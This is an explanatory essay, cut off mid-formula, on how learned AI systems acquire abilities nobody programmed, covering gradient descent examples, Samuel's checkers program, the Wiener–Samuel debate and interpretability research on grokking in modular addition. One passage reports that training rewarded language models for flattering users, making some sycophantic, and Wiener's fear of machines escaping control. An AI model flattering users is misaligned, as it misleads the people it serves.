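# What learned AI systems acquire that nobody programmed, and how far their designers limit them

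## How a learned program differs from a written one

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, people get a machine to do a task by giving it data and a way of scoring its output, instead of writing out the steps. Today's best-known AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are *neural networks*. A neural network is a very long formula, loosely modelled on connected brain cells, that turns one set of numbers into another. Words, images and board positions go in as numbers. Programmers write the code that runs the formula, but not the rules by which the finished system translates a sentence or picks a move.

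People disagree about how tightly programmers limit a learned program. Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, implies a tight limit. Many people who build language models say the systems are "grown, not made", which suggests a much looser one. These views are hard to judge on a large model because nobody can follow its arithmetic, so it helps to start with a model that has a single number in it.

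### One rule, typed and then learned

To make a program double a number, a programmer writes an instruction to multiply the input by two. Anyone can read that rule in the code, and if the answer is wrong, a line of the code is wrong. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) explains in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that an observer can follow this kind of program rule by rule and check the value of every variable.

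The learned version leaves a gap where the rule would go. The programmer writes only y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output and w is a number that nobody has worked out, and sets w to 0. Then come two examples: for an input of 1 the right answer is 2, and for an input of 2 it is 4. The program also needs an *objective*, the score that training pushes up or down. Half the sum of the squared errors will do (the half only tidies the algebra):

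L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

Lower is better. The slope of this curve at any w is 5(w − 2), and where the slope is negative, raising w lowers the error. *Gradient descent*, the standard procedure for training neural networks, moves w a little way downhill, by the slope times a chosen step size. With a step size of 0.1:

new w = w − 0.1 × 5(w − 2)

| Step | w | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Slope | Objective |
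|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | −1.25 | 0.156 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, and after ten steps w is 1.998. An input of 3 now gives almost 6, although no example contained a 3. Performing correctly on inputs that were not in the training data is called *generalisation*.

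Nobody typed "double it", but the designers fixed that answer about as firmly as if they had, because the formula and the two examples leave exactly one value of w with no error. They could also have made the training fail by choosing too large a step size. With a step size of 0.5, w goes to 5, then to −2.5, and keeps moving further from 2 with each step.

If the program has a more flexible formula, y = a + bx + cx², and the same two examples, infinitely many curves pass through both points. Doubling is one of them and gives 6 for an input of 3. The curve x² − x + 2 is another and gives 8. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one generalisation rather than another when the data allow both. Here it comes from the starting point and the procedure. If a, b and c all start at zero and the steps are small enough, gradient descent converges to a = 6/7, b = 5/7 and c = 3/7, because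 it reaches the curve whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares among all the curves that fit. For an input of 3, that curve gives 48/7, or about 6.86.

The answer 6.86 follows entirely from what the designers wrote down, though hardly anyone would have guessed it, and a designer who had doubling in mind would call it a mistake. The designers determined the answer without choosing it, which is hardly possible when the formula has only one number and the examples fix that number.

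### The same procedure with billions of numbers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly a *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). Its designers write or choose four things:

- The *architecture*, the fixed arrangement of computations, which plays the part of y = wx. Most current models use one called the *transformer*, whose "attention" steps weigh which other words matter most for the word in hand.
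- The objective, which for the first and longest stage of training is to predict the next word.
- The training procedure: some variant of gradient descent, its step size, and a rule for setting the starting numbers, usually at random.
- The data. Developers gather text from across the internet, filter out harmful material, delete duplicates and adjust the mix of topics, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts.

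A learned program can take surprisingly little code. Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a small but complete ChatGPT-style system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It has around 8,000 lines of code, and training it to hold a conversation costs about $100 in rented computing.

Training sets the rest, the *weights* (also called parameters), which are the counterparts of w. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts their number in the billions or even trillions and says researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance. The weights therefore start out random, and the output is gibberish at first. In the stage called *pretraining*, the network predicts a word, a separate algorithm shifts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should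 decide?* (2023) gives a sample of the material: "instead of turning left, she turned ___". A network scores better if it makes "right" likely there. OpenAI's staff write that its models learn grammar, many facts, some reasoning and some of the text's biases from billions of such sentences.

None of those things appears in the objective. The writer Sean Trott calls them by-products in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* In his comparison, engineers adjust a machine of cogs and levers until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discover that it can also drive.

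Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes how Kenneth Li of Harvard and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network on millions of matches of the board game Othello, given as bare sequences of moves. They then used a second, miniature network to recover the state of the board from the first network's activity. When they altered that activity to flip a black piece to white, the first network's moves changed accordingly. Li's explanation is that working out the rule behind the games is the best way to compress them. The network was trained to predict the next move, and representing the board helped it do that.

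Shorter stages follow pretraining. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a narrower set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the network produces an output without an example answer to copy, a person or an automatic check scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on the final result, so the designers have specified what counts as success but not how to reach it.

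A model's weights no longer change by the time a user types a *prompt*, the text that a person gives to a finished model. But a prompt can do some of the work of training. If it contains a few worked examples, the model will often treat the next case in the same way. *Scientific American* reports that this surprised researchers, who had expected learning to stop when the weights froze. Answers can also depend on whether a model reasons first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube", while a model that produced intermediate reasoning first gave "coffee bean". These effects make it harder to list what a model can do, so a *capability* is defined as a task that a system can perform when someone sets it up suitably and asks, whether or not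 it tends to do so unasked. An *emergent ability* is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Researchers dispute whether such abilities arrive suddenly.

Designers also still write rules in plain language. OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave, but no computer executes it like code. Staff train models to follow it and then test how closely they do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why the models still depart from it, including that no training process can cover every situation. It also notes that the Model Spec used to tell models to show their working before answering hard calculations, a rule that is now almost unnecessary because newer models learn the habit through reinforcement learning.

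### Four ways to exceed a designer

Someone who claims that a system "went beyond its programmers" may mean that it went beyond their instructions, skill, intentions or foresight. Evidence that it exceeded one of these is often poor evidence that it exceeded another.

A system exceeds its designers' *instructions* when it does something they never specified as a rule, an example or an objective. This is a matter of degree. The one-number doubling program barely qualifies, since y = wx left it no other answer for 3. A stronger candidate is a 2023 demonstration by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, also in Scientific American. He typed in a program for calculating the 83rd Fibonacci number (each number in the series is the sum of the two before it), and one of OpenAI's GPT models worked out the correct result without a tool for running code. When he asked for the 83rd number directly, the model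 got it wrong, so it had probably not just memorised the answer. Such cases are hard to judge without seeing the training data. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained GPT-4, its leading model at the time, so outsiders cannot rule out that the training text contained many programs with their results worked through.

Saying that a system has *skill* can mean that it performs a task better than its designers do, or that it does something for which nobody could have written the program. These two claims tend to get confused. The first is true of a pocket calculator doing long division, although people wrote every rule it uses. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the insides of neural networks, gave image classification as an example of the second in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast. Any of the designers can recognise a cat, but none of them can write down the rules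 for doing it. A trained network recognises cats in pictures it has never processed before, and Havlík observes that this ability is spread across its weights rather than located in any one part. The network may not outperform its designers, but the second claim is still true of it, and that is the claim that bears on whether programmers can build only what they know how to spell out.

Designers also have *intentions*, whether or not they write them down. Even in ordinary software, a bug is code that does exactly what it specifies when the programmer wanted something else. Training adds another way to go wrong, because gradient descent favours whatever scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what people want. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that training often rewarded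 language models for flattering the user, and they think this is probably part of why some became sycophantic. One can accept this mechanism without sharing their view that more advanced AI would kill everyone. OpenAI's staff describe the same problem: a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. The program that gave 6.86 is a small example, since it had a perfect score on both of its examples.

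*Foresight* concerns what the designers predicted, so it depends on them as well as on the system. Surprise alone proves little, because even the patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow a few typed rules exactly, can be impossible to guess without running it. Amodei counts cellular automata among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Designers can foresee even less about learned systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and Trott adds that researchers have hypotheses about which capacities next-word training should produce, but no thorough understanding. This matters for limiting the systems, because people do not test for an ability, or guard against it, if it has not occurred to them that the system might have it.

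### "Grown, not made"

Amodei credits a version of the phrase to Olah. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah said of neural networks that "we don't program, we don't make them, we grow them". He compared the architecture to a scaffold that the network grows on, and the objective to the light it grows towards. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer "Grown, Not Crafted", their chapter title in the *Resources for Chapter 2* of the same book.

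In hand-written software, a programmer turns a goal into readable source code, and the computer runs it. Training goes straight from the objective to the weights. As Olah remarks in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". People can read every weight and still not know which of them produce a given behaviour. Chance also affects the result. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth had the same effect as drawing all the weights afresh.

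Apart from the effects of its random starting values, whatever is specific to a trained network comes from an architecture, an objective and a body of text that people selected, and people wrote most of the text. The comparison with plants is misleading on this point, because a tomato seed contains instructions that natural selection built up long before any gardener touched it, and an untrained network has no equivalent.

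Designers who do not understand a network can still change its data, reward different outputs and train it again, though this control is clumsy. The phrase "creation without understanding" can suggest that they have little power to shape the system, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude this in *Why does gradient descent matter?* They call the result of training "a mostly-working answer stumbled over by a simple optimizer" that tweaks a hundred billion numbers by trial and error. They are right that no engineer chose the answer, but "trial and error" is an unfair description of gradient descent, which calculates from the error which way to move each weight, just as it did for w. Havlík, who uses the phrase "creation without understanding" himself, admits that it exaggerates, because researchers set out to build these networks and know exactly what each artificial neuron computes.

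Trott has used the metaphor of growing a model but now has mixed feelings about it, mainly because it doesn't convey what people fail to understand. He would rather say directly that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but don't always know why it ends up doing other things or how it does them.

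## Samuel's checkers program and the dispute over what a machine can originate

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) included her remark among the nine objections to thinking machines that he set out to answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

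Turing made Lovelace's claim stricter by paraphrasing it to say that a machine can *only* do what people know how to order it to do. The sentence he quotes from her contains no "only". He didn't think she was wrong about the machines of her day, but he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark left open whether someone could build a machine that learned.

### Turing's replies

One version of the objection holds that a machine can never take anybody by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, because he worked out what to expect of them hastily or hardly at all. He expected a critic to say that such surprises came from his own mind and did the machine no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental effort whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

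The critic has the stronger argument. A shopper who adds up a bill carelessly may be surprised by the total on the till, but nobody concludes that the till originated anything. If surprise were the test of originality, a machine would count as more original when its designer was careless.

Turing's diagnosis of the mistake behind the objection is more useful. He wrote that people assume a mind presented with a fact grasps all of its consequences at once, and so see no value in merely working them out. Elsewhere in the paper he describes a small program of his own on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Although he had specified the whole program, he defied anyone to predict, from its replies alone, its answer to a number they had not yet tried.

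His other reply was that people could teach a machine. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this pace some sixty people would need fifty years to program an adult mind. He suggested that it might be quicker to program a child's mind and educate it, using both rewards and punishments and orders in a symbolic language. He had tried this on one simple machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

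A learning machine seems paradoxical because its rules are supposed to determine everything it will ever do, yet learning changes them. Turing resolved this by separating the fixed rules that govern learning from lesser rules that learning can replace, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He also predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. Although this was mostly a proposal in 1950, it answers Lovelace better than his argument that machines surprised him, because even a careful teacher would be ignorant.

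### How Samuel's program chose a move

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on a program that played checkers in his spare time for some years. It first ran in 1952. A version that learned followed in 1955, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. Samuel described the results in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

No computer of the time could play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel put the number of moves to consider at about 10⁴⁰, and considering them all would take 10²¹ centuries at three moves per billionth of a second. His program instead looked a few moves ahead and estimated who was winning.

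To look ahead, the program listed its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. It looked further when a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces is misleading, but never beyond 20 moves.

It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest score on its own turns and the opponent would choose the lowest. Suppose the program has two moves. After move A, the opponent can reach a position that scores +9 for the program or one that scores −4. After move B, the opponent can reach +2 or +1. The program plays B, which guarantees at least +1 by these scores, because a sensible opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −4. This procedure is called *minimax*.

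The scores came from a formula:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature of the board, measured as the difference between the two sides, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. One counted the kings in the centre of the board, another the squares a side could move to, and another the threats to capture a piece. Some combined two simpler features, such as mobility and control of the centre.

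Samuel set the piece advantage himself, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces, and the program could not alter it. He let the program determine how much every other feature should count, and even whether it was good or bad to have. He did not claim that his list of features was a good one. It left out some ideas that expert players seemed to use, because he had tried and failed to define them, and he had found some of the features it did include more or less by accident.

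### How it learned

In the simpler of Samuel's two methods, *rote learning*, the program stored positions it had met in play, along with the scores its search had given them. Suppose it searches three moves ahead and finds a stored position at the end of a line of play. The stored score already reflects a three-move search, so the program effectively looks six moves ahead. If it stores the new score too, it can effectively look even further ahead in a later game.

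Samuel had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win, so every move seemed to lead to a win and the scores did not favor the shorter route. He reduced each score slightly for every move it lay ahead of the current position, so a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

In Samuel's rote-learning experiments, the program stored about 53,000 positions but did not change the weights in the four-term formula he had chosen. It learned to play a very good opening and to recognise most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many stored positions to play the middle game significantly better.

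The other method, learning by generalisation, adjusted the weights. Suppose the formula scores a position at +2, and on the program's next turn the search returns +6. The formula's score was probably too low, so the program gives more weight to features that counted in its favour and less to features that counted against it. If the search returns a lower score, the program makes the opposite correction.

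The program made these corrections indirectly. For each feature, it kept a running record of how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as the error, and it set the weights from those correlations. If a correlation turned negative, the program flipped the sign of that feature's weight. It moved a feature that repeatedly had the weakest correlation to the back of a reserve list and replaced it with the next one on the list.

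This is somewhat circular, because the search uses the formula it is supposed to correct. Samuel argued that the quality of the formula matters less the further ahead the program looks. A crude count of pieces may be a poor guide to the present position but a decent guide to one several moves later, after the captures have taken place. The score from looking ahead is therefore a better estimate, and the program adjusts the formula to bring its immediate score closer to that estimate.

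In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a flaw in this argument. The program could make the two scores match by basing them on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. It would then have nothing left to correct, without having learned to play. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented this, because pieces come off the board and the formula has to account for them.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during a game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to move it away from a combination of weights that no small change would improve.

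Samuel's 1959 paper does not contain the phrase "without being explicitly programmed", although books and courses often credit him with defining machine learning in those words. The paper describes a program of roughly 6,800 instructions, about 650 of them for learning by generalisation. Samuel hoped that learning would eventually remove the need for "much of" the detailed programming.

### How well it played

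Samuel reported a first series of 28 games in which Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all equally weighted.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play, according to Samuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Steadily better, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", in the view of some fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching "a better-than-average player" |

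Alpha's wins over Beta don't measure its progress, because Beta inherited Alpha's improvements and became harder to beat. The weights were also unstable. At least 20 features held the largest weight at one time or another, and two of them regained it with their signs reversed.

After several changes to the program, Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games in a new series, lost four and drew six. Samuel took this as a sign of greater stability, but a programming error had stopped Beta from receiving Alpha's formula for part of the series, which probably weakened Beta. The program now played a good middle game but a weak opening, and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner.

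The program became famous for the claim in Samuel's abstract that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. However, the paper includes no record of games between Samuel and the program, or information about how strong a player he was. The program plausibly beat him, but the paper is poor evidence of how good it was. Samuel also cautioned that he had not run enough games to show that the learning was completely stable or that it would find the best weights.

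The program later won a game against a man often described as one of America's best players, but one game is weak evidence, and Samuel did not claim that the program had reached that level. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that the program played much better but was "still unable to outplay checker masters". By then Samuel had replaced the weighted sum with another scoring method and redesigned the search to look much further ahead, so a good part of the improvement came from his changes rather than the program's practice.

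### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, he argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this made them both effective and dangerous.

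Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he wrote, such machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them, and so they escaped "the completely effective control" of their maker. He admitted that they could consider only a rigid set of factors and were clumsy in the endgame. But their opponents reported original tactics, and Wiener thought the weights showed originality too.

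Wiener conceded that people could perhaps understand any machine they built sooner or later, but possibly too late to matter. A driver who reacts slowly may hit a wall before the brakes do any good. Similarly, the owner of an automatic bottle factory set for maximum production may go bankrupt before finding out that nobody wants the bottles. Wiener wrote that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

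Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the excerpts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. The machine can do none of this until someone has instructed it how to proceed. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

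Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article.

### What "put in" can mean

Wiener and Samuel described the same program and disagreed very little about what it did. Much of the dispute depends on what "put in" means, and the phrase can mean at least three things.

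A result is *determined* by code and data if running the same code on the same data from the same starting point always produces it. Samuel's weights were determined in this sense. When Alpha played Beta, the program received no outside input, so every weight followed from Samuel's code and starting settings. In games against people, the weights also depended on the opponents' moves, but those moves were part of the data. If "put in" means determined, Samuel was right, and Wiener could agree without giving up his argument.

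A result is *specified* if the designers wrote it down. Samuel specified the rules of checkers, the search, the list of features, the piece advantage and the learning procedure, but not the weights. His abstract describes the correct signs and weights as "unknown and unspecified", and the program was plainly not taking them from a list, since its highest-ranked features could return with the opposite sign. If "put in" means specified, what Samuel wrote in 1960 contradicts what he published a year earlier.

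If "put in" means *known in advance*, the programmer didn't put in the weights either, because a programmer who knew the right weights would have typed them.

Samuel could have replied that the rules of checkers determine which weights are good, and that he had typed in the rules. This is true, but the reply relies on the assumption Turing had warned against, that someone who knows the rules also knows everything that follows from them. The rules of arithmetic determine the millionth digit of pi, but someone can write a short program to calculate it and still have to run the program to learn the digit.

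Lovelace's sentence remains true in much the same way. Samuel knew how to order a computer to look for good weights, and the computer did what he ordered. But it doesn't follow that he had to know the weights, or be able to play as well as the program that used them. The objection depends on that further step, and his program is a counterexample to it even if it played only as well as a fairly good amateur.

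Samuel had a stronger case about intentions. He noted in 1959 that if he reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and that practice would make it better at losing them. Samuel set the program's aim, and learning would not have corrected that aim if he had set it wrong.

But his rules did not always serve his aims. The program that counts squares would have followed Samuel's rules exactly and been useless to him. He foresaw that problem, but he discovered others only by running his program. Early versions drew the wrong lessons from an opponent's bad moves, and they credited a spectacular capture to the position just before it instead of the earlier positions that had set it up. These look like unwanted examples of the "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel described, which his rules derived from his aims.

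This is why Samuel's reply misses Wiener's main worry. Wiener's examples are machines and spirits that carry out their instructions to the letter. He retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom nearly drowns the boy by fetching water exactly as he told it to. That is alarming even if machines have no will of their own. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness" in people. If a machine does just what its makers put into it, they have even more reason to be careful about what they put in.

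Wiener overstated his case on control. Samuel could stop the program, restore an earlier set of weights or change the formula by hand, and he describes doing so when learning went wrong. But he could no longer follow the program's reasoning as it played. The program usually took about 30 seconds per move, and scoring one position with 16 features took 7.5 milliseconds, so it could score at most 4,000 positions per move. At one minute per position, a person would need about 67 hours to check all 4,000 and verify a single move. That fits Wiener's point that understanding can come late, though in checkers the delay does no harm because the position stays the same while someone checks it.

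Samuel's choice between magic and the denial of free will leaves out the position that best fits his own program, which is that it used ordinary arithmetic to work out something he did not know. One can hold this position without any opinion about the human will. If originating something requires a cause outside all prior instruction, the program originated nothing. But by that definition it is hard to show that people originate anything either. Turing had already asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

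Wiener's thesis holds up best as the modest claim that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits. Samuel's program learned more than he knew about how much each feature mattered and, if his abstract is right, came to play better than he did. But it could only use features from his list. He wanted it to invent its own but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. If a good player relied on something Samuel had not managed to define, the program could not learn it through practice. Later game programs such as AlphaZero learned without hand-written features.

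## Modular addition: a network that found its own method

Unlike Samuel's checkers program, neural networks form their own features during training, but in a large network those features are hard to identify. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network and a task small enough that they could work out nearly all of the network's method.

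The task is addition *modulo* 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112, dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 37. A twelve-hour clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A programmer can write this in one line of code, but the task is useful for research because people know every right answer and several ways of getting it, and can compare the network's method with theirs.

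### Memorising first, generalising later

The network was a very small transformer with one attention step and one layer of 512 artificial neurons. It took in a, b and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The numbers went in as arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input showed that 100 comes after 99 or is bigger than 50. The network had to learn any such relation from the examples.

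There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. They ran a variant of gradient descent for 40,000 steps, using every training pair at every step. They also applied *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if training on the examples keeps enlarging it.

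By about step 1,400 the network had memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands more steps. At around step 10,000 it climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delay *grokking*, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 5,000 would reasonably have concluded that the network had only learned a table of sums.

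### Adding by turning

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart, then 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3 degrees. These angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37. Completing a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

A network has no dial to turn, so it stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the circle. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

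cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The attention step and the neurons carry out these multiplications approximately. The last part of the network compares the result with every candidate answer c and gives each one a score:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A full turn is 2π radians. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, sets how far round the circle the network moves from one number to the next. Neighbouring numbers are one place apart when k = 1 and twenty places apart when k = 20.

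One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were perfect, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbors. For a = 100 and b = 50, k = 1 gives the correct answer, 37, a score of 1 and the incorrect answer 38 a score of 0.998. A network could separate them by multiplying all its scores by a very large number, but that requires large weights, which weight decay discourages.

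With k = 20, the score for 38 drops to 0.443, but 54 now scores 0.998. It is 17 away from 37, and 20 × 17 = 340, which is three full circuits of 113 plus one place. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has a near-tie of this kind at some distance. Adding the scores from several frequencies solves the problem if their near-ties fall on different numbers. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

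| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Sum of the network's five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.998 | 0.443 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.903 | −0.864 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.630 | 0.492 | 2.59 |
| 54 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.21 |

The last column weights the five frequencies equally, although the real network weighted some more heavily than others. No wrong answer scores above 2.59, far below the correct one. Frequency 14, for example, gives 45 a score of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's, but frequency 35 gives it −0.990, which nearly cancels that score.

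### Reading the method off the weights

Nanda and colleagues began with the table of weights that turns each number into the network's internal code. They applied a *Fourier transform*, a standard calculation that breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, whereas a table of unrelated entries would contain some of every frequency. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six.

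The same five frequencies appeared throughout the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. A weighted sum of five cosine scores like those in the table accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output.

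The waves could still have been a side effect of some other method, so the researchers tested the network by removing parts of its computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. They also blocked the ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, through which the neurons were thought to pass on their results. The error rose to 5.27, higher than the roughly 4.73 of a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability. These results are hard to explain unless the network depends on the five frequencies, and they suggest that the rest of the output was mostly noise.

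They trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four learned to add with angles, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random starting weights determine each neuron's final frequency in a simpler network without attention.

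Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the *training* pairs. Removing them does little harm to a network that has memorised its answers, because memorised information is spread over many frequencies, but it makes a network that adds with angles fail. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the error from this removal grew steadily, although the network's ordinary results on both sets of pairs hardly changed. The network was developing the new method during those 8,000 steps, while its memorised solution still caused errors on unfamiliar pairs. After that, the memorised part shrank away and the test error fell suddenly.

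Weight decay seems to cause this. A memorised table needs larger weights than the angle method does, so once both give the right answers on the training pairs, the constant shrinking of the weights favours the angle method. The researchers' networks never generalised without weight decay or something similar, and with enough training pairs the delay disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, describes grokking as a competition between the two solutions. It adds that Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this account in 2023 to predict effects that nobody had reported, and then found them. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples.

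None of this helps designers predict much. The measurement requires the five frequencies, which the researchers got from the finished network. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

### A function is not an algorithm

In mathematics, a *function* pairs each input with an output. Here, the input is two numbers and the output is their sum modulo 113. An *algorithm* is a series of steps that computes the output from the input. Many algorithms can compute the same function. A person can add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, look up the answer in a table of 12,769 entries, or convert the numbers to angles and add those.

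The network's designers gave it examples of the function, but no one specified the algorithm. The examples did not fully determine the function either, because the memorised solution also fitted them perfectly. The network's inductive bias, which came from its architecture and weight decay, led it towards the solution that uses angles. The designers chose both the architecture and the weight decay, but weight decay only pushes the weights to be small and does not specify any trigonometry.

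Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) suggest in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a language model may be implicitly "programmed" by its training data, and they wouldn't call an ability emergent just because nobody trained for it. This objection is half right for the adding network. The data determined the answers, but a person could read all 3,830 sums without learning that addition can be done with angles and cosines. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve "emergent" for cases where a compact internal description explains what a system does. The adding network looks like a good candidate, because its more than 200,000 weights largely reduce to five frequencies.

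This independence is still modest. The network went beyond its designers' instructions, but it ended up doing exactly what they wanted, and they could have written a better adding program themselves. Mathematicians have long used circles to represent remainders, which is partly why Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method. They needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network, and they think larger ones will require automated methods. A language model's command of grammar, for instance, is far more complex than the five waves this network uses.

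### A different architecture, a different algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a network can learn modular addition without adding angles. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared a normal one with one whose attention they had fixed so that it always gave both numbers the same weight. Both networks learned the task, and both arranged the numbers in circles. The normal one added angles, a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, but the one with fixed attention used a different method.

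They call its method the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice the point falls in. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1 o'clock, and the three midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Every other total has its own line. The score for a candidate c is then

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

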